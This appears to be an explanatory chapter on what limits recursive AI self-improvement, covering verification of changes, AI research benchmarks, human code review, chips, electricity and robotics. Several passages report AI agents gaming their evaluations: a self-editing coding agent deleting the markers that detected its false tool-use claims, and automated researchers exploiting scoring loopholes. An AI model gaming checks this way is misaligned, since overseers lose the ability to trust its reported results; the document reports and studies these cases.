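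A more intelligent system could often avoid the wait by predicting the result. It could study old medical records, test the drug on short-lived animals, look for early warning signs in blood samples, or simulate the body. Each method assumes that quick observations can reliably predict slow effects. A better scientist would choose better assumptions and might have suspected the danger of diethylstilbestrol from its chemistry and from animal tests. But if the available evidence fits both a safe drug and a harmful one, the system can't tell which it is without new evidence.

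Slow data would limit an intelligence explosion only if the AI needed it to improve itself. Ord's theorem would rule out singular growth if every round of self-improvement depended on an experiment with a fixed minimum length. But AI research relies mostly on software tests that take seconds and training runs that take months, so waiting for long-term evidence is a much greater obstacle to curing diseases than to building better AI. A superintelligence built in 2030 might design a promising drug in an afternoon, but doctors might have to wait until 2050 to confirm that it was safe to take for twenty years.

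## Verification: who checks that a change is an improvement

Before a system adopts a change to itself, someone or something has to check whether the change is an improvement. Most research ideas fail, so a system that adopted every proposed change would soon get worse.

A test that is usually right may still not be good enough. Suppose a system considers 100 changes to itself, of which ten would raise its ability by 1% each and the other 90 would lower it by 1% each. A test that is right 90% of the time passes nine of the good changes and nine of the bad ones. The system adopts all 18 and ends up about where it started. But if each of the 18 looked like a 1% gain, the system now appears about 20% better.

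If the test's mistakes are random, running it twice largely solves the problem. About eight good changes and only one bad one pass both times, for a real gain of about 7%. Repeating a biased test doesn't help. A test that favours longer answers will favour them just as much the second time, so the same nine bad changes pass again. The next generation then starts with their defects and may help to design the next test. Errors can accumulate in this way when the test differs from the real objective, and Liu and colleagues regard this as one of the main obstacles to reliable self-improvement.

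The test also has to get stricter if good changes become rarer. If only one change in 100 is an improvement, a test that passes 90% of good changes has to pass fewer than 1% of bad ones to accept at least as many good changes as bad.

### Changing only after a proof

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the strictest test in 2003. His Gödel machine is a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, code, surroundings and goal. One part of the program works on the goal while another searches for proofs. The machine switches to new code if it finds a proof that switching now would achieve more, on average, than searching further. The new code can also replace the proof search, so the machine can improve its method of finding improvements.

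Every change a Gödel machine makes to itself is a good decision if its axioms are true, but proofs of useful changes are very hard to find, and nobody has built a practical Gödel machine. Such a machine might prove that a rearranged piece of code gives the same results in half the time. To prove that a new training method would produce a better language model, it would need a mathematical theory of what neural networks learn from human writing, which nobody has. It would therefore reject most of the changes that have driven recent AI progress.

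Two theorems limit what such a machine could prove even with better theories. Turing proved that no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it ever stops. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to every non-trivial question about what programs compute, such as whether a program sorts lists correctly. Suppose a method could answer that question for every program. To find out whether a program P stops, we could write a new program that first runs P and then sorts a list in a way we know works. The new program sorts correctly exactly when P stops, so the method would also tell us whether P stops, which is impossible.

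Rice's theorem rules out a method that can determine, for every program, whether it sorts correctly. It is still possible to prove that a particular program does. A self-improving system can use a method that sometimes returns "don't know", and discard any change that gets this result. It can also write its successor so that it is easier to prove correct. The theorem doesn't apply to questions with a time limit, since we can find out whether a program finishes a given task within a million steps by running it for a million steps.

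Martin Löb's 1955 theorem makes it difficult for a system to trust a successor that reasons as it does. Suppose a system accepts only what it can prove from certain axioms, and its proposed successor uses the same axioms. To approve all of the successor's future conclusions in advance, the system must prove that anything provable from those axioms is true. Löb showed that axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only for statements they can already prove. If they could prove this for every statement, including false ones such as 0 = 1, they would also prove that 0 = 1 and so be worthless.

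Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this "Löbian obstacle" to self-modifying AI in 2013. A system can often prove that a weaker set of axioms is sound, but if each generation could approve only a successor with weaker axioms, the systems would lose reasoning power at every step. Löb's theorem still allows a system to check its successor's proofs one at a time, or to use evidence weaker than proof, such as a long record of correct answers.

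### Changing after a trial

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces proof with trial and error. It is a coding agent that edits its own code, and each new version attempts a set of programming tasks. Versions that still work go into an archive, from which the system picks parents for later versions. It sometimes picks a version with a mediocre score, because that version's descendants may do better. On a sample of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, the success rate rose from 20% to 50%.

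These gains came from a better harness, since the underlying language model did not change. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that some parts of the search process also stayed fixed. The system was therefore improving only some of the components that produce its improvements.

Trials make it possible to approve changes that nobody could prove to be good, but a system can learn to pass them without getting better. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop the agent from claiming to have used tools that it hadn't used. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect these false claims.

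Trial results also depend partly on luck. A version that solves half of 200 tasks could easily have solved seven more or fewer by chance. Reliably distinguishing a one-percentage-point improvement from luck would take about 20,000 independent tasks for each version. This is a problem for a loop that progresses through many small gains.

### When checking is easier than doing

Checking a completed sudoku is much easier than solving one. A system that is better at recognising good answers than at producing them can improve without outside help by generating many answers, keeping the ones it judges correct, and training on those.

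In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Yuda Song and colleagues measured how much language models could gain this way. Their "generation-verification gap" is the improvement in accuracy when a model filters its own answers. Suppose a model gets 20% of answers right and accepts 80% of its correct ones. The gap then depends on how many wrong answers it also accepts:

| Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy of the accepted answers | Gap |
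|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 60 points |
| 20% | 50% | 30 points |
| 60% | 25% | 5 points |
| 80% | 20% | none |

Song and colleagues found that a version of the gap grew with the computation used in pretraining. The gap was close to zero for recalling facts, since a model that doesn't know a fact usually can't recognise it either. The gap nearly closed within a few rounds when models trained on their own filtered answers. These models were far weaker than today's, but the bottom row of the table applies to any system. If a model is as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one, it learns nothing from its own filtering, however many answers it generates.

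### What a proof guarantees

In mathematics and some kinds of software, the check can be almost perfect. A small program can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean or Rocq. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that this makes proof-writing an ideal task for language models. If a model writes an invalid proof, the checker rejects it and the model tries again.

Computer programs can check proofs much too long for people to read. In November 2026 Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 160 years, in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Six checking programs have accepted the proof, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026).

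Models can now do something similar for ordinary software. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that such proofs used to take years of expert work. The proofs are about 239 small programs that developers use to test the libraries for crashes by feeding them random inputs. Random testing can cover only a sample of inputs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover every input up to 64 megabytes, but they apply to a mathematical model of the processor and operating system.

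A proof that a program is correct establishes only that it meets its specification, the formal statement of what it should do, and the specification may be wrong or incomplete. For example, a specification for a sorting program might require only that the output be a list in increasing order. A program that always outputs an empty list would meet this specification, because nothing in it requires the output to contain the same items as the input.

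In October 2026, OpenAI released 290 machine-checked files with its AI-written mathematics papers, and about 38 of them didn't state the theorem claimed in the corresponding paper. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing the specification and the assumptions. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about formal verification but isn't reassured when a system is called "formally verified", because such systems can still have bugs.

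A self-improving AI could prove that a rewritten piece of training code does the same calculation as the old one in less time. Nobody knows how to specify formally what makes a better researcher, so the AI couldn't prove that its successor is one and would have to test the successor's research ability instead.

### Tests of research judgment

AI does best in such trials when the goal comes with a score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the open AI safety problem of how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. A method scores 0% if the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 100% if it does as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 23%. The copies of Claude then worked for five days, about 800 hours in total,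 and reached 97% at a cost of about $18,000.

The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem, wrote the scoring system and gave each agent a different starting direction. Without those directions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and made much less progress. The agents could submit as many attempts as they liked and see a score each time, so some of the 97% may come from methods that suit this particular test.

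Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports mixed results from further tests. The best method scored 94% on mathematics problems and 47% on coding, about twice the human result. The next best scored 75% on mathematics but made coding worse. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. That simple trial tested only one idea, so it is weak evidence that such discoveries can't transfer. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's later paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, found that automated researchers could reduce ten measurable safety problems and that their best methods generalised.

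Some of the agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually correct, so it had the strong model pick that answer and ignore the teacher. Another was supposed to train a model to judge whether code was correct, but instead it ran the code and read off the results. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in this kind of research is shifting from coming up with ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't exploit.

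Judgment within a project is harder to score. Anthropic collected 129 cases in which researchers had taken a detour, and the best model's suggestions beat the researchers' choices in 64% of them, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. In control cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the model's suggestions won only about 20% of the time. At those rates, the model would match the researchers overall only if about two-thirds of their decisions were detours.

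Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on entire research projects, in what they call shadow evaluations. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished conference papers, one question per agent, with six days, $3,000 for model use and further credit for experiments. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. One paper received 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

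The agents did all the engineering without help. They ran hundreds of experiments, fixed crashing machines and proposed hypotheses similar to the authors' own. But they abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and unconvincing tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unused.

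The agents also had AI reviewers, whose comments matched many of the experts' criticisms. In fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of rethinking the research. Here too, checking research looks easier than doing it, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as good. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that people have found unsupported or fabricated claims in other AI-written papers that had passed automated review.

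The shadow evaluations covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them, so we can't infer how often agents fail. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways. Newer models may do much better. On public leaderboards that *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 10% and GPT-6 Astra scores 65%.

More recent models did well in a test that isolates the design of experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave people and models eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data. Participants decided which experiments to run and what to conclude, while a separate AI agent wrote all the code. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on one chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

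Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it typically needed less than half the computation to reach the same score. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months.

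The models could see a reliable score after each attempt, which researchers at the frontier often can't. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real. The best experts measured how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored any gain smaller than that variation, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run.

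Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' submissions and found none with a genuinely new component. None of the experts' submissions had one either, so the tasks may not have required invention. The tasks also came with the problem already chosen, so TasteVal doesn't measure the separate skill of deciding which problems are worth solving.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) come closer to measuring it in *TASTE*. They asked models to choose the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs, and compared the choices with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another person. But according to an exchange in the comments on *TASTE*, the human judges agreed more than chance would predict only after discussing their differences, and the models had no such discussion. If experts barely agree on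 which proposal is better, it is hard to say how far behind them a model is.

### The queue for human review

At Anthropic, AI now writes code faster than people can review it. This is an example of Amdahl's law, since the step that hasn't sped up limits the speed of the whole process. Suppose a team can review 100 changes a week and its AI agents start writing 800. After ten weeks, 7,000 changes are waiting, which would take 70 weeks to review. The team can read less carefully, read only the riskiest changes or let AI do the reviewing.

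Ammann (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, describes the same gap across the software industry and expects it to spread to science and engineering. The programme aims to close the gap with AI-assisted mathematical modelling and formal verification.

Anthropic tested its automated Claude reviewer on past code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website. People had missed those bugs, so Claude can add to human review. The test didn't measure how often Claude would miss bugs that people catch.

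AI review is less reliable if the reviewer has the same blind spots as the author or as other reviewers. Suppose a program has 100 bugs and each reviewer catches 90 of them. Only about one bug gets past two reviewers whose mistakes are independent, but if both miss the same ten, the second review adds nothing. A company can look for shared blind spots by planting known bugs, using models from different developers and having people examine a random sample of changes in depth. These checks still take some human time, though much less than reading every change.

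### Deciding what counts as better

People's role as skilled checkers is probably temporary. Machines already check formal proofs better than people do, and there is no obvious reason for people to stay better at spotting bugs or badly designed experiments. A superintelligence would be better than people at nearly all kinds of checking. People might still distrust it and insist on checking its work, since a system that is very good at finding errors could also be very good at hiding them.

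Choosing the goal takes value judgments as well as skill. Suppose an AI that answers medical questions has two possible successors. On a set of 100 questions, the first answers 90 correctly and declines ten, while the second answers 94 correctly and gets six wrong. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a declined question earns 0, the second is better only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.67 points. A more intelligent system could predict the harm from wrong answers far more accurately than we can. But how much harm to accept in return for four more correct answers depends on what people value. The system might predict their choice correctly, but what they actually wanted would still determine whether the prediction was right.

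Self-improvement could still continue without people. A Gödel machine's goal is written into its axioms, and it could pursue that goal through any number of rewrites without human input. An AI company could likewise tell a system to keep reducing the computation needed for a given benchmark score, then leave it alone for many generations.

But if people specified the goal slightly wrong, the system could keep getting better at the wrong thing. In the experiment with weak teachers, the agent that ran the code it was meant to judge raised its score very effectively. The researchers disqualified it because they wanted a method for supervising models stronger than the teacher, and the score didn't fully measure that.

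## Chips, power and physical labour

A system that could check all its own improvements would still run on chips that people make, in buildings that people wire. Improving hardware is slower than improving software because every round includes physical work. AI could speed up much of that work and might one day do all of it, but forecasts of when range from less than ten years to never.

### From a design to a running chip

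An AI chip starts as a design at a company such as NVIDIA or Google. Engineers describe the circuits in code, test the code in simulation, and use software to place billions of transistors. Designing a chip usually takes one to three years, although NVIDIA releases a new generation about every year because its teams work on several at once. Design is the easiest step to automate, since it happens on computers and most of the results can be tested in simulation. Google already uses AI to arrange blocks of circuitry on its AI chips.

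Printing the finest circuits requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and it ships a few dozen a year. Inside each one, a laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second to produce the light, and extremely smooth mirrors from the German company Zeiss focus it. Researchers started work on EUV in the 1980s, and chipmakers began mass production with it around 2019. AI could help design a successor, but someone would still have to build prototypes, find out why they fail, and set up suppliers for parts that nobody has made before.

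The printing happens in factories called fabs. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the leading AI chips. A silicon wafer goes through more than a thousand steps over three or four months, and overhead vehicles already carry it from machine to machine. The people in a fab mostly maintain the machines and find the causes of defects. Building a new fab takes thousands of construction workers and two to four years. TSMC broke ground on its first advanced fab in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024.

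A packaging plant then joins each processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which come almost entirely from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Other factories build the packaged chips into servers, and construction crews and electricians put up the data centre. Elon Musk's company xAI got 100,000 chips running in Memphis in 122 days in 2024, but it used an existing factory building and brought in gas turbines.

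### Rounds that take years

Ord's generation times run from seconds for a new harness to decades for a successor to EUV. The other hardware loops fall in between:

| What changes | Typical time for one round | What is hardest to shorten |
|---|---|---|
| The harness | seconds to hours | testing |
| Pretraining | months | the training run |
| Chip design, with existing factories | 2 to 3 years | making and testing samples |
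| Number of fabs | 2 to 4 years | construction and installing machines |
| Lithography method | 10 to 30 years | prototypes and new suppliers |

Automating design would shorten the chip loop less than we might expect. Suppose a new chip takes 18 months to design, 4 to make as a sample, 6 to test and correct, and 4 more to reach volume production, for a total of 32 months. If AI made design 100 times faster, it would take about five days, but the full round would still take 14 months. A company that trains an improved model every three months would get through four or five software rounds in that time. To go much faster, chipmakers would need simulations good enough to replace most of the testing, or a quicker way to make samples. (The numbers are invented, but the proportions are realistic.)

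Companies can also make more chips from existing designs. This accounts for much of the recent 3.3-fold annual growth in the world's stock of AI chips, and it depends on factories, memory and electricity.

### Packaging, memory and electricity

In its November 2026 *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency expects data centres to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030 (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports that this is twice the current level and that 93 large AI sites have a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts. At the ratio of chips to power in NVIDIA's design for a 100-megawatt site, 50 gigawatts would run about 20 million Rubin chips.

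Supply is currently a bigger obstacle than money. Five technology companies now invest more each year than the whole world invests in producing oil and gas, according to the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026). Yet the agency's forecast for 2030 has hardly changed since 2025, because of years-long shortages of advanced packaging, memory, transformers, gas turbines, grid connections and new transmission lines.

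Getting around one shortage often makes another worse. Some American developers who can't wait for a grid connection are installing their own gas generators, and orders for gas turbines to power data centres rose 70% in 2025, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of such on-site gas power by 2030.

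Some of the delay comes from how grids are run and regulated rather than from construction. Worldwide, more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects, including wind and solar farms, batteries and data centres, are waiting for a grid connection. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* estimates that up to 1,600 gigawatts of this could connect in the near term if grid operators used their existing lines more flexibly and regulators changed the rules. AI could help plan these changes but couldn't grant the permits.

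Electricity could slow the growth of computing power considerably. AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than the year before, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Suppose that pace continues, and chips keep doubling in energy efficiency every 2.7 years. After five years, these data centres could do about 27 times as much computation as now. If the stock of chips instead kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would be about 390 times as large. Either the power supply has to grow faster or computing power will grow more slowly than it has. (Chips have recently gained more than the 2.7-year trend by calculating with shorter numbers, but four-bit numbers can't get much shorter.)

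Anthropic accepts that chip fabrication, grid expansion or the speed of the links between chips might limit AI progress more than intelligence does, although it considers a stall unlikely. An electricity shortage would limit the purchase of more computing power more than it would limit an AI improving its own software on chips that are already running.

### How hardware growth could speed itself up

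In 2025 Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, of the research group Forethought, compared three kinds of intelligence explosion: one in software alone, one that also includes chip technology, and a "full-stack" one that includes chip production as well. They expected the second and third to start later but to have more room to grow, since they don't depend on getting ever more out of a fixed set of chips.

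Davidson and Hadshar then estimated how fast physical production might grow. At first, AI would direct human workers, which Davidson and Hadshar think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. For example, a novice with a camera and an earpiece could repair an unfamiliar machine while an AI explained each step. Robots would then replace the workers, and the system of robots and factories could copy itself about once a year. Much later, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

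In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill argue that the case for recursive self-improvement is stronger in physical industry than in software. One reason to think so is that software improves only when someone has a new idea, and ideas get harder to find, whereas a robot factory can grow by building a copy of itself.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast this copying could go, assuming that AI can already do all the work people do. Binder applies the mathematician John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which an economy can expand to government tables of what 402 American industries bought from one another in 2017. Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double its physical output in about a year, or in well under two years once construction delays are included.

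The American economy grows far more slowly than this because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Extra factories would be pointless without workers to run them. With robot workers, the economy could put nearly everything into growth. To double in a year, it would have to build about as many machines, buildings and power stations as it already had. If it reinvested only half its output, doubling would take 20 months. Even if robots and chips cost ten times as much, it would hardly matter, because they would make up a small fraction of everything produced.

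The estimate doesn't depend on new inventions, which makes it stronger than most forecasts of this kind. But the tables record averages and put the most advanced AI processors in the same industry as ordinary chips, so they can't show that one company, ASML, makes all the EUV machines. Output of steel, solar panels and robots might double every year while the supply of leading AI chips grew only as fast as ASML and its suppliers could expand. An automated economy could use older printing methods, but its chips would then need more power for the same work.

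Growth would also be slower at first than the headline figure. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. Even that would be much faster than recent growth in the United States, where generation barely increased between 2005 and 2020.

Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that better AI won't remove these obstacles. Even an economy in which machines mostly trade with other machines would have to deal with existing power grids, property rights and regulators. Finding a way around a bottleneck also takes time. When Indian drug makers invented cheaper production methods in the 1990s, those methods took years to reshape the industry. Binder replies that a ban or a slow regulator in one place would push the robots into a neighbouring jurisdiction, because whoever allowed them would become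 far richer. That is a good argument that restrictions wouldn't last for ever, but it gives little indication of whether they would last five years or thirty. Technologik also expects very fast growth eventually, but not in the wider economy this decade.

Physical growth this fast could not last long on Earth. The sunlight reaching the ground carries roughly 4,500 times as much energy as people now use, so energy use could double only about 12 times before matching it. If energy use grew in step with output, an economy that doubled every year would need all that sunlight after about 12 years, and one that doubled every week would need it within three months.

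### Hands, repairs and numbers

All of this depends on robots that can do most physical jobs, which don't exist yet. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra debates the question with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee. As Cotra understands it, factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, but the robots aren't very useful. She suspects the problem is more their "brains" than their bodies, in which case progress in AI would fix much of it.

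Good evidence supports Cotra's view. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons now operate with them, so machines can do skilled work when something competent controls them. AI is also getting better at controlling robots, which can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes.

Lee thinks robot bodies are a serious problem too. The human hand is full of touch sensors and can pick up something fragile without crushing it, which is still difficult for robots. People also work for decades and heal when they cut a finger, whereas a prototype robot may run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs within days.

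Repair costs could easily determine whether robots are profitable. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of someone who costs $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. But if it broke down every week, it would do only about $5,000 worth of work between repairs. If each repair cost more than that, the robot would lose money however cheap it was to buy. A manufacturer will often do better with a simple fixed arm and a person who brings it the parts.

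Lee's pessimism comes partly from watching simpler robots. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots from Starship delivered lunch, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The robots worked well and Starship has grown a great deal since, but they still aren't everywhere.

Suppose that manufacturers make 10,000 useful humanoids in the first year and double production every year after that. They will have made more than a million after seven years and more than 100 million after fourteen. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of "bodies", while Lee speaks of 100 million to a billion, which would take at least several years longer to make. These timelines don't include the years before humanoids become useful.

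Binder and Lee disagree less about partial automation than they seem to. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 tasks could move to that one. Lee expects machines to do 95% to 99% of many jobs, with people doing the rest. By Binder's arithmetic, that would allow the economy to grow between 20-fold and 100-fold while still depending on people. The workers would have to be where the remaining tasks are, though, such as at a mine in Chile.

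### An AI population that maintains itself

Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, chips, factories, power stations and robots that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every person suddenly died. A very capable AI wouldn't qualify if people still ran the power stations, because it would lose electricity before it could build robots to run them. Self-sufficiency therefore depends on both what the AI can do and how widely companies have put AI and robots to work.

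At first such a population might grow by making its software more efficient, so that more copies fitted on the same chips. Once those gains ran out, it would have to mine quartz, refine it into silicon, make wafers and chips, and build the data centres and power stations to run them. It would also have to keep repairing the equipment used at each step.

Cotra thinks this could happen within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years and a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. Cotra expects companies to automate the AI supply chain within a couple of years of having the technology, because it would be very profitable. Lee expects the step from a working humanoid to a huge, cheap and easily repaired fleet to take 10 to 20 years alone.

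They also disagree about know-how. Lee asks how long it would take to restart the world's fabs if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained. He thinks it could take decades, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular defect. Cotra answers that companies will have trained AI on this kind of work by then, and that a more intelligent system could rediscover the rest by trial and error. Both of Cotra's answers are plausible for fabs, where automation would be valuable, but weaker for the thousands of obscure suppliers further up the chain, which have less reason to record what their workers know. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to fill those gaps.

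Humanoid robots could make AI self-sufficient within ten years only if useful ones appeared soon and production doubled every year from then on. Cotra's forecast also allows for another route, in which a superintelligence invents small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Duckweed, a tiny water plant, can double in a few days with little more than light, water and nutrients, which shows that fast self-copying is possible. But nobody knows how to build a machine that copies itself that quickly and also makes computers.

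Nobody has counted how many people the AI supply chain depends on now. Cotra guesses tens of millions, and she would like researchers to map the whole chain and track how the number changes. A fall to tens of thousands would be much better evidence of progress in automating physical work than a video of a robot dancing, because dancing is easier for a machine than picking up an egg.

### If nobody replaced the chips

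Suppose all chip production stopped tomorrow, but existing data centres kept their power and maintenance. If chips fail at random and last five years on average, the number of working chips shrinks by about 18% a year. If every chip instead lasts exactly five years, few fail at first, because the stock has grown so quickly that most chips are new. Nearly all of them then fail over a period of about two years.

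Better algorithms would offset the losses for a while. At the rate of 2.5 times a year that Cunningham and colleagues found for pretraining, effective compute would change as follows:

| Years without new chips | Chips left, random failures | Effective compute | Chips left, exact five-year life | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 2.0 times | 99% | 2.5 times |
| 3 | 55% | 8.6 times | 91% | 14 times |
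| 4 | 45% | 18 times | 70% | 27 times |
| 5 | 37% | 36 times | 0% | 0 |

With random failures, efficiency would need to rise by only 22% a year to make up for the lost chips. Efficiency would probably grow by less than a factor of 2.5 a year, because researchers achieved that rate with a growing supply of chips for experiments. The gains would also end at some point. Every tenfold gain in efficiency makes up for about 11.5 years of failures. If algorithms could improve a thousandfold before reaching their limit, effective compute would be back where it started after about 35 years and would then keep falling.

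If every chip lasts exactly five years, efficiency gains don't help after the last one fails. A system that foresaw this could ration its chips. If chips wear out only while running, using a tenth of them at a time would make the supply last fifty years instead of five, and a tenfold gain in efficiency would make up for the lower speed.

The power would probably fail much sooner than the chips. Most gas-fired power stations store little fuel on site, so they would stop soon after the pipelines did. Storms would gradually bring down power lines, and nobody would repair them. Solar panels and batteries could keep some data centres running for years, but only until a pump, fan or transformer broke and no robot could replace it.

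## Whether a finite superintelligence would still need people

A machine's limits create a need for people only where people don't have the same limits. A superintelligence therefore won't necessarily have gaps for people to fill, though people sometimes reason that it always will because no real system can be infinitely intelligent. The need for people can also shrink without any gain in intelligence, as it would if a robot could replace a broken electrical transformer.

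Whether a system needs people depends on what it can do, and at what cost, compared with what they can do. A system that can't forecast the weather a year ahead has nothing to gain by asking people, because they can't either. But a system of unlimited intelligence with no robots would still need someone to repair its pumps.

### Three kinds of need

A superintelligence could have a technical, economic or legal need for people. Suppose a transformer fails at its data centre. The need is technical if no robot can replace the transformer, because the system can't carry on without an electrician. It is economic if a robot could do the job for $500 but an electrician charges $200, because hiring the electrician saves $300. It is legal if the electrical code requires a licensed person to approve the work, even when a robot could do it for less.

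Technical need ends once machines can do a job at all. Cotra calls this point "adequacy" when it applies to a whole sector. Economic need ends when people are no longer worth the expense and trouble of working with them. Legal need ends when a government changes or stops enforcing the rule that requires people, which could happen without any advance in AI.

Most of the technical help AI needs from people today, such as skilled repairs and the review of AI-written code, looks temporary. The main exception is information about what people want. But some economists and writers argue that people would remain economically useful even to a machine that did everything better than they could.

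### Why a better worker might hire a worse one

The argument is a version of the one that the economist David Ricardo used in 1817 to explain trade between countries. Suppose an AI and a person can each spend an hour on research or on inspecting equipment:

| | Research in an hour | Inspections in an hour | Research given up for each inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of the AI | 1,000 units | 100 | 10 units |
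| One person | 1 unit | 2 | half a unit |

The AI is 1,000 times as good as the person at research and 50 times as good at inspections. But the AI gives up 10 units of research for every inspection it does, while the person gives up only half a unit. The person therefore has what economists call a comparative advantage in inspections.

Suppose the AI gives the person 5 units of research for each inspection. In an hour, the person does two inspections and receives 10 units, ten times what they could have produced alone. The AI gives up 10 units but produces 20 more in the time it would have spent on those inspections. Both are better off at any exchange rate between half a unit and 10 units per inspection.

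Hall applied similar reasoning to self-improvement in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* (2009). He estimated that about 30,000 people in the United States worked in fields related to AI, so a single human-level AI working on itself would add only about as much as one more researcher. He argued that it would do much better to work as an accountant and spend its salary on new hardware every year.

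The AI would eventually get better at making its own chips, but Intel would improve too, so Hall concluded that the AI would always do better to buy chips. An AI that did everything itself would fall steadily behind the market.

This argument is convincing for one system among many of similar ability, but less so for a company that runs millions of copies of a system, because the copies could do more research than the whole industry the company would otherwise buy from. A system that kept its discoveries secret might also pull ahead of Intel.

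Hall's argument also doesn't require any of the sellers to be human. In an example he called fanciful, the 30,000 researchers resign, 30,000 AI copies replace them, and the researchers' salaries pay for the servers. He calculated that after a decade the copies would be doing the work of about 5 billion people. AIs like these could depend heavily on trade while needing very little human labour.

### Scarce chips and shared energy

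The economics writer Noah Smith (2024) argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that it can make sense to employ people even for work that AI does better. In his example, a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. Using the computing power for medicine instead of engineering would lose $1,000, so the human doctor should see the patient even though the AI is five times better at it.

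Technologists often reply that computing power will become too cheap for this to matter. Smith answers that as AI produces more, society will become richer and want more from AI. However many chips exist, someone will still have to choose what to use them for, and the least valuable jobs may go to people.

Smith's argument depends on AI needing something that people don't, such as chips. Energy and land don't qualify, because people need them too. If AI's owners could turn more energy directly into more AI, they might bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford fuel or food. Smith thinks something like this happened to horses, which lost their places in cities when the land and labour that supported them became more valuable for other things.

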